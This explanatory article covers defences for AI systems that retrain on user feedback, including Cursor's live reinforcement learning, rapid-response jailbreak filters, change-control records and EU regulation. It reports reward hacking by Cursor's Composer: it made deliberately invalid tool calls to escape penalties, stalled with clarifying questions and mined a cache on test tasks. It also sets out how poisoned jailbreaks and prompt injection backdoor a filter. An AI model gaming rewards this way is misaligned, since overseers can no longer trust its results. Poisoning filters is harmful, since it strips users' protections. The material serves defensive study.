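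They also tested a version that selects from real preference data without writing or altering any text. It picks pairs of answers that a model with a given trait would tend to agree with. Training on these selections made models sycophantic or otherwise misaligned, even when a different model had made the selection. An attacker might achieve something similar by choosing which ordinary chatbot answers to upvote, although the experiment used whole datasets selected this way, not a few votes among many honest ones.

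Computing on the whole dataset can reveal what reading it does not. If the teacher's instruction affected the numbers, a model that receives the same instruction should find those numbers easier to predict. Hu, Koyejo and Potts therefore search for the instruction *s* that minimises:

average of −log *p*(answer | question, *s*)

Their method, called SALVE, first finds a string of numbers that works well in place of a written instruction. It then asks the model to put those numbers into words, one sentence at a time, and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. In 18 of 20 runs, the resulting instruction named the right animal. For comparison, the researchers showed GPT-5.4-mini examples from the data and the scores of its earlier attempts, then had it propose instructions. None of its 20 runs named the animal, and one described the teacher as a "strict numeric puzzle solver".

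SALVE had an easier task than a developer would have with user feedback, because all the lists in each dataset came from one teacher with one instruction. If only 0.1% of the items in a batch carried a hidden trait, the instruction that best predicted the data would probably describe the honest majority. A developer could run the search separately on each group of linked accounts, where items with the trait would make up a larger share of the data.

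## A coding assistant and a jailbreak filter that retrain quickly

Reading samples and searching for hidden traits take time, but some developers retrain their models every few hours. The developers of the coding assistant Cursor do this because its models learn best from reactions to their latest version. Developers of jailbreak filters do it because a new way past a model's safeguards keeps working until the filter learns to block it.

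### How Cursor turns reactions into rewards

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the product is now called Grok Build.

One of its models, Tab, suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its training with a simplified reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, then:

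expected reward for showing a suggestion = 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Tab therefore maximizes its reward by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code.

The retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of every 79 and see about 49 unwanted suggestions instead of 70.

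This method needs on-policy data, meaning reactions to suggestions from the model being trained. Each training step estimates which changes to the model would raise its average reward, and the estimate is correct only if the current version made the suggestions. Once the model changes, Cursor has to release the new version and collect new reactions, which took 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab.

Cursor later applied the idea to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours. Software in the editor records how people respond to Composer's work, and Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. Cursor then adjusts the model's weights and runs the new checkpoint (a saved version of the model) through several test suites. If nothing has become significantly worse,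 Cursor releases the checkpoint and starts again.

At that speed, Cursor could release 67 checkpoints in two weeks, so if it held data for that long, it would train Composer on reactions to a model 67 versions old. Jackson and colleagues say older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving some users the retrained model. Its edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. The post gives no margins of error. Daily Dose of DS, which dates the post to March 2026, gives kept edits and dissatisfied messages as examples of the rewards. If they were, two of the three results partly measure what Cursor trained the model to do, a weakness that OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o also had.

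### When discarding data teaches the model to fail

Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, because Cursor would discard the example and Composer would receive no negative reward.

A simple reward shows why this paid off. Suppose success earns 1 and failure costs 1, and the model succeeds with probability *p*:

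expected reward for trying = *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

When a broken call is discarded, its reward is 0. If a task has a 20% chance of success, trying it has an expected reward of −0.6, so the model does better by making a broken call. The same is true of any task with less than a 50% chance of success. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. If each one gets a reward of −1, the model can no longer gain by making them.

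Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Without a correction, it would have edited far less often. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

No attacker was involved in either case. A gate can cause the same problem whenever the model's own behaviour affects what the gate rejects. If an anomaly filter drops unusually long sessions, the model might learn to prolong sessions that are going badly. Gates that filter by account carry less of this risk, because a model cannot choose its users. For other gates, the developer can track how much data each rule discards on each kind of task. If the share of data a rule discards on difficult tasks rises from 1% to 5% over a few checkpoints, the model may be exploiting that rule.

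Jackson and colleagues argue that this behaviour, which they call reward hacking, is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because real users want the work done. They note that this holds only if the reward captures what users want. GPT-4o's users rewarded flattery, so their reactions did not expose it as a fault.

### No published defence against hostile users

The Composer post describes regression tests but no defence against users who give dishonest reactions. In Sequoia Capital's later *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, says Cursor looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" with an answer and updates the model every few hours. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, reports further reward hacking on synthetic tasks. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover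 cache. Cursor used AI monitoring tools to diagnose such problems. Neither source discusses hostile users, but Cursor may have defences it keeps private, since Cassano declined to describe the reward signal.

An attacker could accept insecure suggestions and reject safe ones, much like the dishonest voters in *LLM Hypnosis*. The volume of honest data should make this difficult. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, or at least 25 million in a 1.5-hour cycle, so 2,000 dishonest reactions would be less than 0.01% of them. The attacker can also reinforce only what the current model suggests, and would probably have to repeat the attack for many cycles, because each cycle replaces the old data. However, 2,000 dishonest reactions could still make up most of the reactions to code for a rarely used library.

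Contribution caps and trust weights would suit this system because neither requires a wait. Cassano expects the interval between updates to grow eventually, as agents work for longer before a user can judge the result, and this could give Cursor more time to hold data before retraining.

### Expanding one caught jailbreak into many

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards. Many developers try to block such prompts with a filter, often a smaller language model, placed in front of their chatbot. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) notes that people have publicly broken even advanced defences within hours of release. It proposes detecting new jailbreaks as people use them and quickly retraining the filter, instead of trying to block every possible jailbreak in advance.

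The method has three steps:

1. The developer finds a successful jailbreak by checking the chatbot's answers after sending them.
2. A language model, the expansion model, writes many more prompts in the same style, each asking for something different and harmful.
3. The filter trains on these prompts together with harmless questions from ordinary users.

Peng and colleagues tested this on six kinds of jailbreak, with up to 1,000 expansion attempts for each. After the filter had learned from one caught example of each kind, the success rate fell by 99.6% for further jailbreaks of those kinds and by 93.6% for modified versions.

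When the filter trained only on repeated copies of the caught examples, 12% of the test jailbreaks succeeded, compared with about 1.3% after full expansion. The filter rejected few additional harmless questions, but the test questions came from the same collection as the training ones, so it might reject more harmless questions from other sources.

A two-week hold on the caught examples would leave the jailbreak working for two more weeks. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that even a fast response is too slow if a single answer can cause serious harm, and they warn that attackers who knew about the method might find ways to exploit it.

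### Eighteen poisoned examples

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found such a way in *Rapid Poison*. They write that Anthropic uses rapid response in its ASL-3 safeguards, a set of protections against misuse of its more capable models. Their attacker can only submit jailbreaks and cannot change labels or the harmless training data. Each poisoned jailbreak must still work as a jailbreak, or the developer would not collect it.

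The simulated developer had 900 caught jailbreaks, called references. The expansion model turned them into 3,000 training examples, and the developer added 3,000 harmless questions. Poisoning 18 references was enough to poison about 60 examples, or 1% of the training set. Souly and colleagues needed a similar number, 50 to 90 examples, for their backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Each row of the table is a separate attack at this poisoning rate.

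| Error in the retrained filter | Poisoned filter | Clean filter |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks harmless questions about professional law | 98% | Near 0% |
| Blocks harmless multiple-choice questions | 100% | Near 0% |
| Lets through harmful requests that contain a trigger | 87% | 6% |

The errors were often narrow. In attacks on five academic subjects, the filter blocked an average of 77.8% of questions on the target subject and 4.7% on the others. An attacker could use this to make a chatbot useless for lawyers while most other users noticed little. With a different trigger, the backdoor let through 96% of harmful requests.

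The poisoned filters had also passed a basic test. Huang and colleagues trained each one until it correctly classified at least 90% of the held-out examples for every kind of jailbreak. Those examples came from the same process as the training data, and some were poisoned. A holdout replay with trusted legal questions would have caught the first attack easily.

### What two gates stopped

Huang and colleagues tried placing a gate before the expansion. A language model read each reference and decided whether somebody had tampered with it. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned references and rejected 3.8% of the clean ones. For the attack that was hardest to detect, it missed 24.1% of the poisoned references.

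With 18 poisoned references, about two would get through on average. To get 18 through, an attacker would have to submit about 175, or 75 for the attack that was hardest to detect. If all 900 references were clean, the developer would lose about 34 of them, or about 4%, to false rejections. That is low compared with the 15.5% of clean files that one malware filter rejected.

Removing only the suspicious part of a reference worked badly. The cleaning left nothing in 35% of the detected cases and left traces of the tampering in 56%. Rejecting the whole reference is simpler and safer.

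The other gate was a hardened expansion model. The expansion model reads text from an attacker, which may contain instructions meant for the model, a technique called prompt injection. The researchers replaced the original model with Meta SecAlign, which is trained to ignore such instructions. In the attack on legal questions, the share of harmless questions the filter blocked fell from 98% to 0%.

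This was a single attack using fixed, handwritten text. Huang and colleagues expect attackers who adapt their text to the defence to do much better, and they cite other work that has already broken SecAlign. A hardened model may also write less useful examples. In Peng and colleagues' tests, replacing the weakest expansion model with the strongest cut the success of jailbreaks by about 40%, so choosing a model only for its resistance to attack can weaken protection against jailbreaks.

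Hardening also protects only the expansion step. The backdoor still formed when the researchers put poisoned examples directly into the training set.

### Options for a fast loop

The next table shows four options applied to two of the faults above. Only the first option was tested directly. The entries for the other three are inferences from how the faults behaved.

| Option | Filter that blocks legal questions | Backdoor with a secret trigger |
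|---|---|---|
| Gate before expansion | Prevents it if the gate recognises the poison | Prevents it if the gate recognises the poison |
| Release to a few users first | Shows it if enough of them ask about law | Probably misses it |
| Comparison with a slower, trusted model | Shows it if the test includes law | Misses it unless the test includes the trigger |
| Automatic rollback | Shortens it once another check raises an alarm | Does nothing until somebody finds it |

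#### Checking before data multiplies

A gate before the expansion has far fewer items to check. In Peng and colleagues' main test, six caught jailbreaks led to about 6,000 attempts at expansion. At a minute each, a person could read the six jailbreaks in six minutes but would need about 100 hours to read the attempts. A mistake at this gate is also more serious, because one poisoned reference could become hundreds of training examples. In Huang and colleagues' tests, each reference became only about three examples, so a system that expands more heavily might need fewer than 18 poisoned references to reach the same poisoning rate.

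The developer can also avoid training in a hurry. Peng and colleagues had a language model write text-matching rules to block jailbreaks that had been caught. Rules written from one example of each kind of jailbreak cut the success rate of further jailbreaks of that kind by a factor of more than 15. The rules worked less well on modified versions of the jailbreaks, but staff can read a rule, test it on past traffic and delete it at once if it causes trouble. A rule could block the new jailbreak today while the references wait in quarantine for a few days, which would recover some of the benefit of waiting.

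#### Releasing to a few users first

A staged release gives a candidate model to a small share of users and expands only if their results look normal. Cursor's live training already works somewhat like this. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies some of Cursor's training infrastructure, told Sequoia Capital that training on real users amounts to running A/B tests, so the model must be good before it goes live. Cursor also compares models using both offline tests and results from live use.

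Suppose a poisoned filter handles 1 million prompts a day and 0.5% of them are harmless questions about law. A full release would wrongly block 4,900 of these questions a day, while a release to 1% of users would block 49. If the filter normally blocks 1% of all prompts, the daily number of blocked prompts from that 1% of users would rise from about 100 to 149, which is enough to raise an alarm.

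Small changes take much longer to detect. If 10% of coding sessions normally end in a dissatisfied message and a bad checkpoint raises this to 10.3%, the developer needs about 159,000 sessions in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A popular product might collect that many within a five-hour cycle, but a small one could need weeks.

A partial release also leaves most accounts on the old filter, which still lets the new jailbreak through. For filters, it makes more sense to run the candidate silently on all traffic and record what it would have blocked. This follows Bursztein's advice to compare two classifiers on the same traffic. The silent run delays protection by a few hours, but the candidate's mistakes don't affect users during that time.

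#### Keeping a slower model for comparison

Comparing each checkpoint only with the previous one misses gradual decline, which adds up quickly in a fast loop. If every checkpoint does 0.1% worse than the last and only a drop of at least 0.5% fails the test, all 67 checkpoints in a two-week period will pass, and the model will end up about 6.5% worse. Composer's editing rate fell gradually in this way.

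The developer can keep a second model that trains only on data that has completed a hold, and compare every fast checkpoint with it. The developer needs to investigate any difference before rejecting a checkpoint, because the fast model should behave differently on the newest jailbreaks, but a sudden difference on legal questions would be much harder to explain.

The operator of a jailbreak filter can keep both versions running and block any prompt that either one blocks. In the backdoor test, the clean filter missed 6% of the harmful requests that contained the trigger. If the slower filter performed equally well, the pair would miss at most 6% of those requests instead of 87%. The slower filter would not help with jailbreaks that only the new filter had learned to recognise. It also would not reduce the number of legal questions wrongly blocked, and it would add its own false alarms.

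#### Rolling back automatically

OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the previous GPT-4o after deciding to withdraw the flattering version. A system that ships every five hours would release four or five more checkpoints in that time, each built on the faulty one. An automatic rollback needs a saved earlier version and a preset limit that triggers it, such as a 20% rise in blocked prompts.

In *Bots for the last mile*, Lalkaka announced Rollouts, a Cursor tool of this kind, in September 2026. It follows a code change into production, flags regressions and acts to restore a healthy state. It handles software changes, and the announcement does not mention model checkpoints. The closest evidence for models is Hu and Duan's method, which returns to an earlier model after an alarm but might miss a narrow backdoor.

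Restoring the old model does not remove the poisoned data, and the fault will come back if the next training run uses the same batch. The system should therefore return the batch to quarantine when it restores the model. It should restore the last checkpoint from before the fault began, which may be several versions earlier than the latest release.

Attackers may even want a rollback. They could poison a jailbreak filter so that it blocks harmless questions, which could force the developer to restore a version that was not trained on the latest jailbreaks. Huang and colleagues describe a similar risk, in which too many false alarms lead the developer to make the filter less strict. The developer can limit the harm from a rollback by keeping the text-matching rules for recent jailbreaks separate from the model, so that they stay in force.

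## Recording gate decisions in change control

A rollback only works if staff know which data went into which model. Companies that run software already use change control to track this kind of information.

Suppose an engineer wants to change the payment page of an online shop. She writes a proposal explaining what will change and why. Colleagues assess the risks and test the new page on a copy of the site, and someone other than the engineer approves the change. The team then releases the page and keeps the old one ready in case they need to restore it. They document all of this in a single change record, so that someone who joins the company a year later can see who decided what, and on what evidence.

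### When the change is a batch of data

A retraining run can go through the same steps, but data makes most of them harder. An approver can read 40 altered lines of code but not 90,000 votes, so she has to judge the gates' results. Reading the votes wouldn't tell her how the model will behave either, so the assessment has to include training a candidate. Undoing the change is also harder than restoring a line of code, because training spreads each vote's influence across the model's weights. To remove that influence reliably, the developer has to train again without the vote.

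*LSREL07-BP03 Use staged validation and data quarantine mechanisms*, written by Amazon Web Services (AWS) for life sciences companies, recommends a quarantine store, automated checks, human review of whatever fails them, and an audit trail. The checks look for wrong formats, missing information and biologically impossible values, so they would catch a broken instrument but not a well-written false vote. AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* recommends recording who changed the training data and when, keeping old versions of both data and models, and comparing each new model with the last one.

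### Approving a run and approving a gate

Most developers retrain too often to debate every run. If a coding assistant is retrained every five hours, for example, there is no time to meet about each run. Developers can instead approve the procedure once, including the data sources, the gates and their thresholds, and then check only that each run followed it. Software can approve a checkpoint that passes the preset tests and file the record, while a person decides what to do about failures and exceptions.

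Changing a gate needs its own approval, whether the change is raising a contribution cap from 20 votes to 50, replacing the model that judges conversations, giving the anomaly filter a new baseline, or accepting votes from a new app. An account's trust weight can change every day under the normal procedure, but a new formula for calculating it is a change to the gate.

A loosened gate affects every later batch, whereas a bad batch affects only one model and any later models built on it. Developers may also be tempted to lower the threshold when a candidate fails its holdout replay by half a point just before a release, because that is the quickest solution. Applying new settings only from the next batch can remove most of that temptation.

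Staff can assess a proposed setting by running the old and new versions of the gate on several past batches and looking at the items whose outcome changes. If a higher cap would have let in 9,000 more votes a month, they should find out who cast them. The European standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025) supports this kind of review. Provision 5.1.3-1.1 requires developers to address any security risks that arise when they add or update a setting.

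During an attack, staff may need to tighten a gate immediately and get approval afterwards. They should still record the change, because a stricter gate may reject a lot of legitimate data.

### One batch through six gates

The company and all the figures in this example are invented. The company runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions for online shops and retrains it every month on customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. In March 2026, the company receives 120,000 votes from 41,000 accounts.

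| Gate | Votes in | Change | Votes out | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed inclusion (14 days) | 120,000 | −1,800 | 118,200 | The company closed the voters' accounts during the hold, mostly for payment fraud |
| Contribution cap (20 votes per account) | 118,200 | −21,400 | 96,800 | Software kept a random 20 votes from each heavy voter |
| Anomaly filter | 96,800 | −3,900 | 92,900 | The conversations were too unlike the trusted baseline |
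| Human review | 92,900 | +700 and −540 | 93,060 | Reviewers restored some votes and removed others |
| Trust weighting | 93,060 | None | 93,060 | Lower weights make these votes count as 57,400 full votes |
| Holdout replay | 93,060 | −2,060 | 91,000 | The candidate passed only without one shop's votes |

The reviewers read 1,000 votes that had passed the filter, half chosen at random and half from suspicious accounts. Twelve of these votes approved answers that sent customers to a fake refund page. They came from four accounts, which had joined on the same day as 23 others and voted on the same answers. The company removed all the votes from these 27 accounts, 540 after the cap.

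The reviewers also checked the votes that the filter had rejected and found 700 on conversations in Welsh, which the baseline hardly contained. A Welsh speaker read 100 of them and found nothing wrong, so the head of the review team overrode the filter and restored all 700. The decision was reasonable but not certain, since a clean sample of 100 still leaves room for about 20 bad votes among the 700. If this happens every month, somebody should propose adding Welsh to the baseline, which would be a change to the gate.

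The first candidate model failed the holdout replay because its score on delivery questions fell from 91% to 84%, and the company allows a drop of at most three points in any group. The team retrained several times, leaving out a different shop's votes each time, and traced the problem to one shop that promises next-day delivery. Its customers had honestly upvoted answers that were wrong for every other shop. Without those 2,060 votes, the score returned to 91%.

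In total, the company left out 29,000 votes, or 24% of the batch, almost three-quarters of them because of the cap. Most of the rejected votes were probably honest, and these figures don't show how much poison the gates caught or missed.

The resulting change record might look like this.

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Change | Retrain model 8 on the March votes to produce model 9, using the approved procedure with no gate changed |
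| Batch | Votes received 1–31 March 2026; hold ended 14 April; one hash for the 120,000 votes received and another for the 91,000 used |
| Sources | 37 shops' websites and one phone app; a list of vote IDs, each with a date and a pseudonym for the account |
| Gate versions and thresholds | Hold of 14 days; cap of 20; filter version 3.2, rejecting scores above 0.98; trust formula 2; replay set 11, allowing a fall of 3 points per group |
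| Rejected | 1,800 from closed accounts; 21,400 over the cap; 3,900 by the filter, of which 700 restored; 540 from linked accounts; 2,060 from one shop |
| Override | Head of review restored 700 Welsh votes after a colleague read 100 |
| Objection | One reviewer found model 9 too quick to promise refunds; the approver ordered a test on 200 refund questions, which found no increase over model 8 |
| Replay results | First candidate failed on delivery questions (84%, against 91% for model 8); final candidate scored 91%, and no group fell by more than 1 point |
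| Training | Starting model, code version, settings and random seed |
| Approver | Head of customer support, who took no part in the training; 24 April |
| Way back | Model 8 and its hash, with the trust weights and filter baseline saved before this run |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one vote produces a different code, so staff can later confirm that a stored batch is the one the model trained on. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, recommends hashes and a signed ledger that people can add to but not alter. It also advises developers to abort a training run if the database fails its certificate check. These measures guard against tampering after collection, but a matching hash does not mean that the votes are honest.

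The failed candidates belong in the record too. If a bad model has a 5% chance of passing the replay by luck, a team that trains ten independent bad versions has about a 40% chance of getting at least one through. An approver who sees only the version that passed cannot account for this.

A named person must answer each written objection. In its account of the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI does not say who overruled the testers' doubts.

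### Why miss rates cannot simply be multiplied

With six gates in a row, it is tempting to multiply their miss rates. If an anomaly filter misses 10% of poisoned items and an AI judge misses 20%, the two together would seem to miss 2%. The correct formula is:

P(both miss) = P(filter misses) × P(judge misses an item that the filter missed)

The second factor is 20% only if the two gates' misses are independent, meaning that the judge does equally well on the items the filter missed and the items it caught. The misses often won't be independent, because some poison is harder for every gate to detect.

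Suppose a test set contains 1,000 poisoned items, of which 900 are clumsy and 100 are fluent.

| | Clumsy items missed | Fluent items missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 0 | 100 | 100 (10%) |
| Judge alone | 100 | 100 | 200 (20%) |
| Both gates together | 0 | 100 | 100 (10%) |

Multiplying the miss rates predicts that 20 items will get through, but 100 do, so the judge adds nothing. If an attack needs 50 items, the prediction suggests that it will fail, even though twice that many get through. Without knowing how the misses overlap, the developer can conclude only that the combined miss rate is between zero and the lower of the two rates, which is 10% here.

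Even the correct figure applies only to that mixture of poison. An attacker who learns that fluent items get through can send 1,000 of them, raising the combined miss rate to 100%. *Phantom Transfer* describes poison that got past every data filter tried against it, so adding another filter of the same kind might not have helped.

Gates that use different evidence should be less likely to miss the same items. A text filter and a cap on accounts fail for different reasons, although an attacker with good writing and many accounts could still defeat both. A developer can measure how often gates miss the same items by adding known poison to a copy of the batch, which must be kept out of training, and running every gate on every item, including items that an earlier gate rejected. If none of 200 planted items gets past all the gates, the developer can be 95% confident that the combined miss rate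 is below 1.5% for poison of that kind.

A holdout replay does not belong in this multiplication because it passes or fails a whole model instead of single items. Its chance of detecting an attack also depends on the earlier gates. If they remove 80% of the poison, the rest may change the model enough to help the attacker but too little for the replay to detect. Developers should therefore test the replay on poison that has passed the other gates.

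### Taking a batch back out

ETSI's standard warns that developers usually discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". Provision 5.2.4-2.1 therefore recommends that developers record where they got public training data and when, so that they can check whether a reported attack affected their datasets. Recording the source and date is just as useful for votes.

In July, one of the invented company's shops complains that the chatbot sends people with cancelled orders to a fake refund page. Staff search the stored conversations for the page's address and find 300 votes from 15 accounts in the March training set. The voting patterns match those of the 27 accounts that the reviewers had removed, so the spring review caught only part of the campaign.

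By then the company has released models 10 and 11, each built on the model before it, so the poisoned votes may have affected all three models since March. The team checks that model 8 does not have the fault and restores it the same day. It then removes the 300 votes and retrains from model 8 on the March, April and May batches in order, with new refund questions in the replay set. If the company had trained every model from the same starting point on all its stored votes, one retraining run would have been enough. A spam filter made of separate monthly models that vote, as in Wang and Feizi's defence, would be even easier to repair, because the developer could drop the March model.

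The gates also need repair. Since March, the 15 accounts may have earned high trust weights, and their conversations may have entered the filter's baseline. If the team restores only the model, the same attacker can return with more influence than before, so the record's last entry includes the saved trust weights and baseline.

The NSA advises against storing suspicious data, which makes sense for data that might enter a training run. But the company recognised the second group of accounts by comparing them with votes it had rejected. A separate store that training software cannot read would keep rejected data available for such comparisons and out of training.

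### What privacy law lets the record keep

A list of who voted on what is personal data if the company can link it to people. EU data protection law gives people a right to have such data erased in many circumstances, and the AI Act does not override it. Article 19 of the Act, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires a system's automatic logs to be kept for at least six months unless data protection law provides otherwise.

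Suppose 200 of the March voters, who each cast one of the 91,000 votes, ask the company to delete their data. Once the company deletes those votes, the hash of the whole batch no longer matches, and nobody can rebuild model 9 exactly. A separate hash for each vote solves part of the problem, because staff can still verify the other 90,800 votes and record that 200 were deleted on request. But a hash of a short message is not anonymous, since somebody can hash likely messages until one matches. The company can prevent this by mixing a secret random number into each hash and destroying that number when it deletes the vote.

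Attackers can also hide their traces by deleting accounts. If an attacker deletes 15 fake accounts after the model has trained on their votes, the evidence may disappear while the effect on the model remains. The company can at least keep totals that identify nobody, such as how many votes each gate rejected and why. How much more it may keep for security purposes depends on the applicable law.

How long the company keeps the votes also limits how it can repair a model. If it deletes all votes after a year and discovers the poison after 18 months, it can restore an older model but cannot retrain on a cleaned version of the batch. The company can keep the decision record much longer, because the record is mostly counts, settings and staff names.

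### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act is binding law, but its provisions on retraining apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. According to the National Law Review (2026), these include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A spam filter or a shop's chatbot would not normally be classed as high-risk.

The provisions do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, postponing the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). For high-risk AI in products such as medical devices and machinery, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives a start date of 2 August 2028.

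Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to remove or minimise the danger of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations (feedback loops)". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes such a loop as a cycle in which a model's outputs change the data it later receives. If a credit model rejects everyone from one district, the lender gets no data on who there would have repaid a loan, so retraining the model on its own results cannot correct the mistake. This can happen without an attacker, and a filter that looks for unusual data would not detect it.

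Paragraph 5 requires, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set (data poisoning)", but does not specify which ones. A developer can also meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 through the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as far as its declaration of conformity with that law covers them. Recital 19 of the amendment confirms this (Council of the EU, 2026). That route probably does not cover feedback loops, which the AI Act treats as a matter of robustness.

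Article 12 requires high-risk systems to allow "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". These logs cover events in the system's operation, including those that might reveal a risk or a substantial modification. They are not a record of gate decisions. The closest equivalent is the technical documentation in *Annex IV*, on the European Commission's site, which must include:

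- where training data came from, how the developer obtained and selected it, and how it cleaned the data (point 2(d));
- any changes to the system that the developer has planned in advance (point 2(f));
- test logs and reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons" (point 2(g));
- relevant changes made during the system's life (point 6).

The developer must keep this documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market. The guide to the documentation from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has a separate section on tracking changes.

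Article 43(4) makes the difference between a run and a gate change legally important. After any "substantial modification", a high-risk system must be assessed again for conformity with the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn, *Article 43* (European Commission) exempts changes that the developer determined at the first assessment and described in the documentation. The 2026 amendment did not change Article 43(4).

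It is unclear whether a model retrained offline once a month "continues to learn", but this may not matter much, because the Act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes planned in the first assessment. A developer who describes its monthly retraining and gates in advance should therefore not need a new assessment for each run. An unplanned gate change needs one only if it affects compliance with the Act or changes the system's purpose. For example, removing the filter the developer named as its main defence against poisoning would probably affect compliance. Raising a cap from 20 to 25 probably would not, and the developer could also describe a permitted range for the cap in advance.

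Developers of most stand-alone high-risk systems outside biometrics carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so no outside body checks the gates before release. The authorities can still ask for the documentation later.

### Guidance, standards and a draft

The NSA guidance advises verification and validation "each time new data or user feedback is introduced into the model", and cleaning the data before every training run. Most of its advice fits the evidence on poisoning, but two recommendations do not.

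The guidance treats slow changes as more likely to be natural drift and abrupt ones as more likely to be an attack. That may be true on average, but the Boiling Frog attack on the backbone monitor worked because it was slow. Staff who apply the rule to every alarm would dismiss such an attack as drift. The guidance also suggests adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, but clean data did not stop the gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

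ETSI adopted its standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, although many of its provisions use "shall". Provision 5.2.1-4.1 requires developers to check and sanitise data, and to do so again when they revise a model "in response to user feedback or continuous learning". Weaker provisions, which use "should", recommend documenting the sources of operational feedback (5.2.4-1.1), being able to restore a known good state (5.2.1-3.1) and testing a major update as if it were a new model (5.4.1-2).

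ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a voluntary standard for managing AI within an organisation, and companies can seek certification against it. It covers planned changes, data quality and the origin of data in general terms, and companies choose their own gates.

The draft of Annex 22, the EU's planned rules for AI in medicine manufacturing, is stricter. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) said manufacturers should not use dynamic, adaptive or probabilistic models, including large language models, for critical tasks. A model that learns during use would not qualify, though one that stays fixed between approved releases might. After a 2025 consultation suggested support for allowing generative AI in manufacturing, EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 and was still considering the question. The draft is not yet a rule, and its position on adaptive models may change.

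None of these texts requires trust weights, and they rarely name specific gates.

| Text | Status | Gates or similar checks it names |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Outlier detection, as an example of data cleaning; tests against thresholds set in advance, which a holdout replay could provide |
| NSA guidance | Advice | Anomaly detection; testing after new feedback; a review period before publishing snapshots of sites such as Wikipedia |
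| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary standard | Limits on the rate of access to a model, which resemble a contribution cap; security tests before release |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary standard | None specifically |
| Annex 22 | Draft | Excludes adaptive models from critical tasks instead of gating their data |
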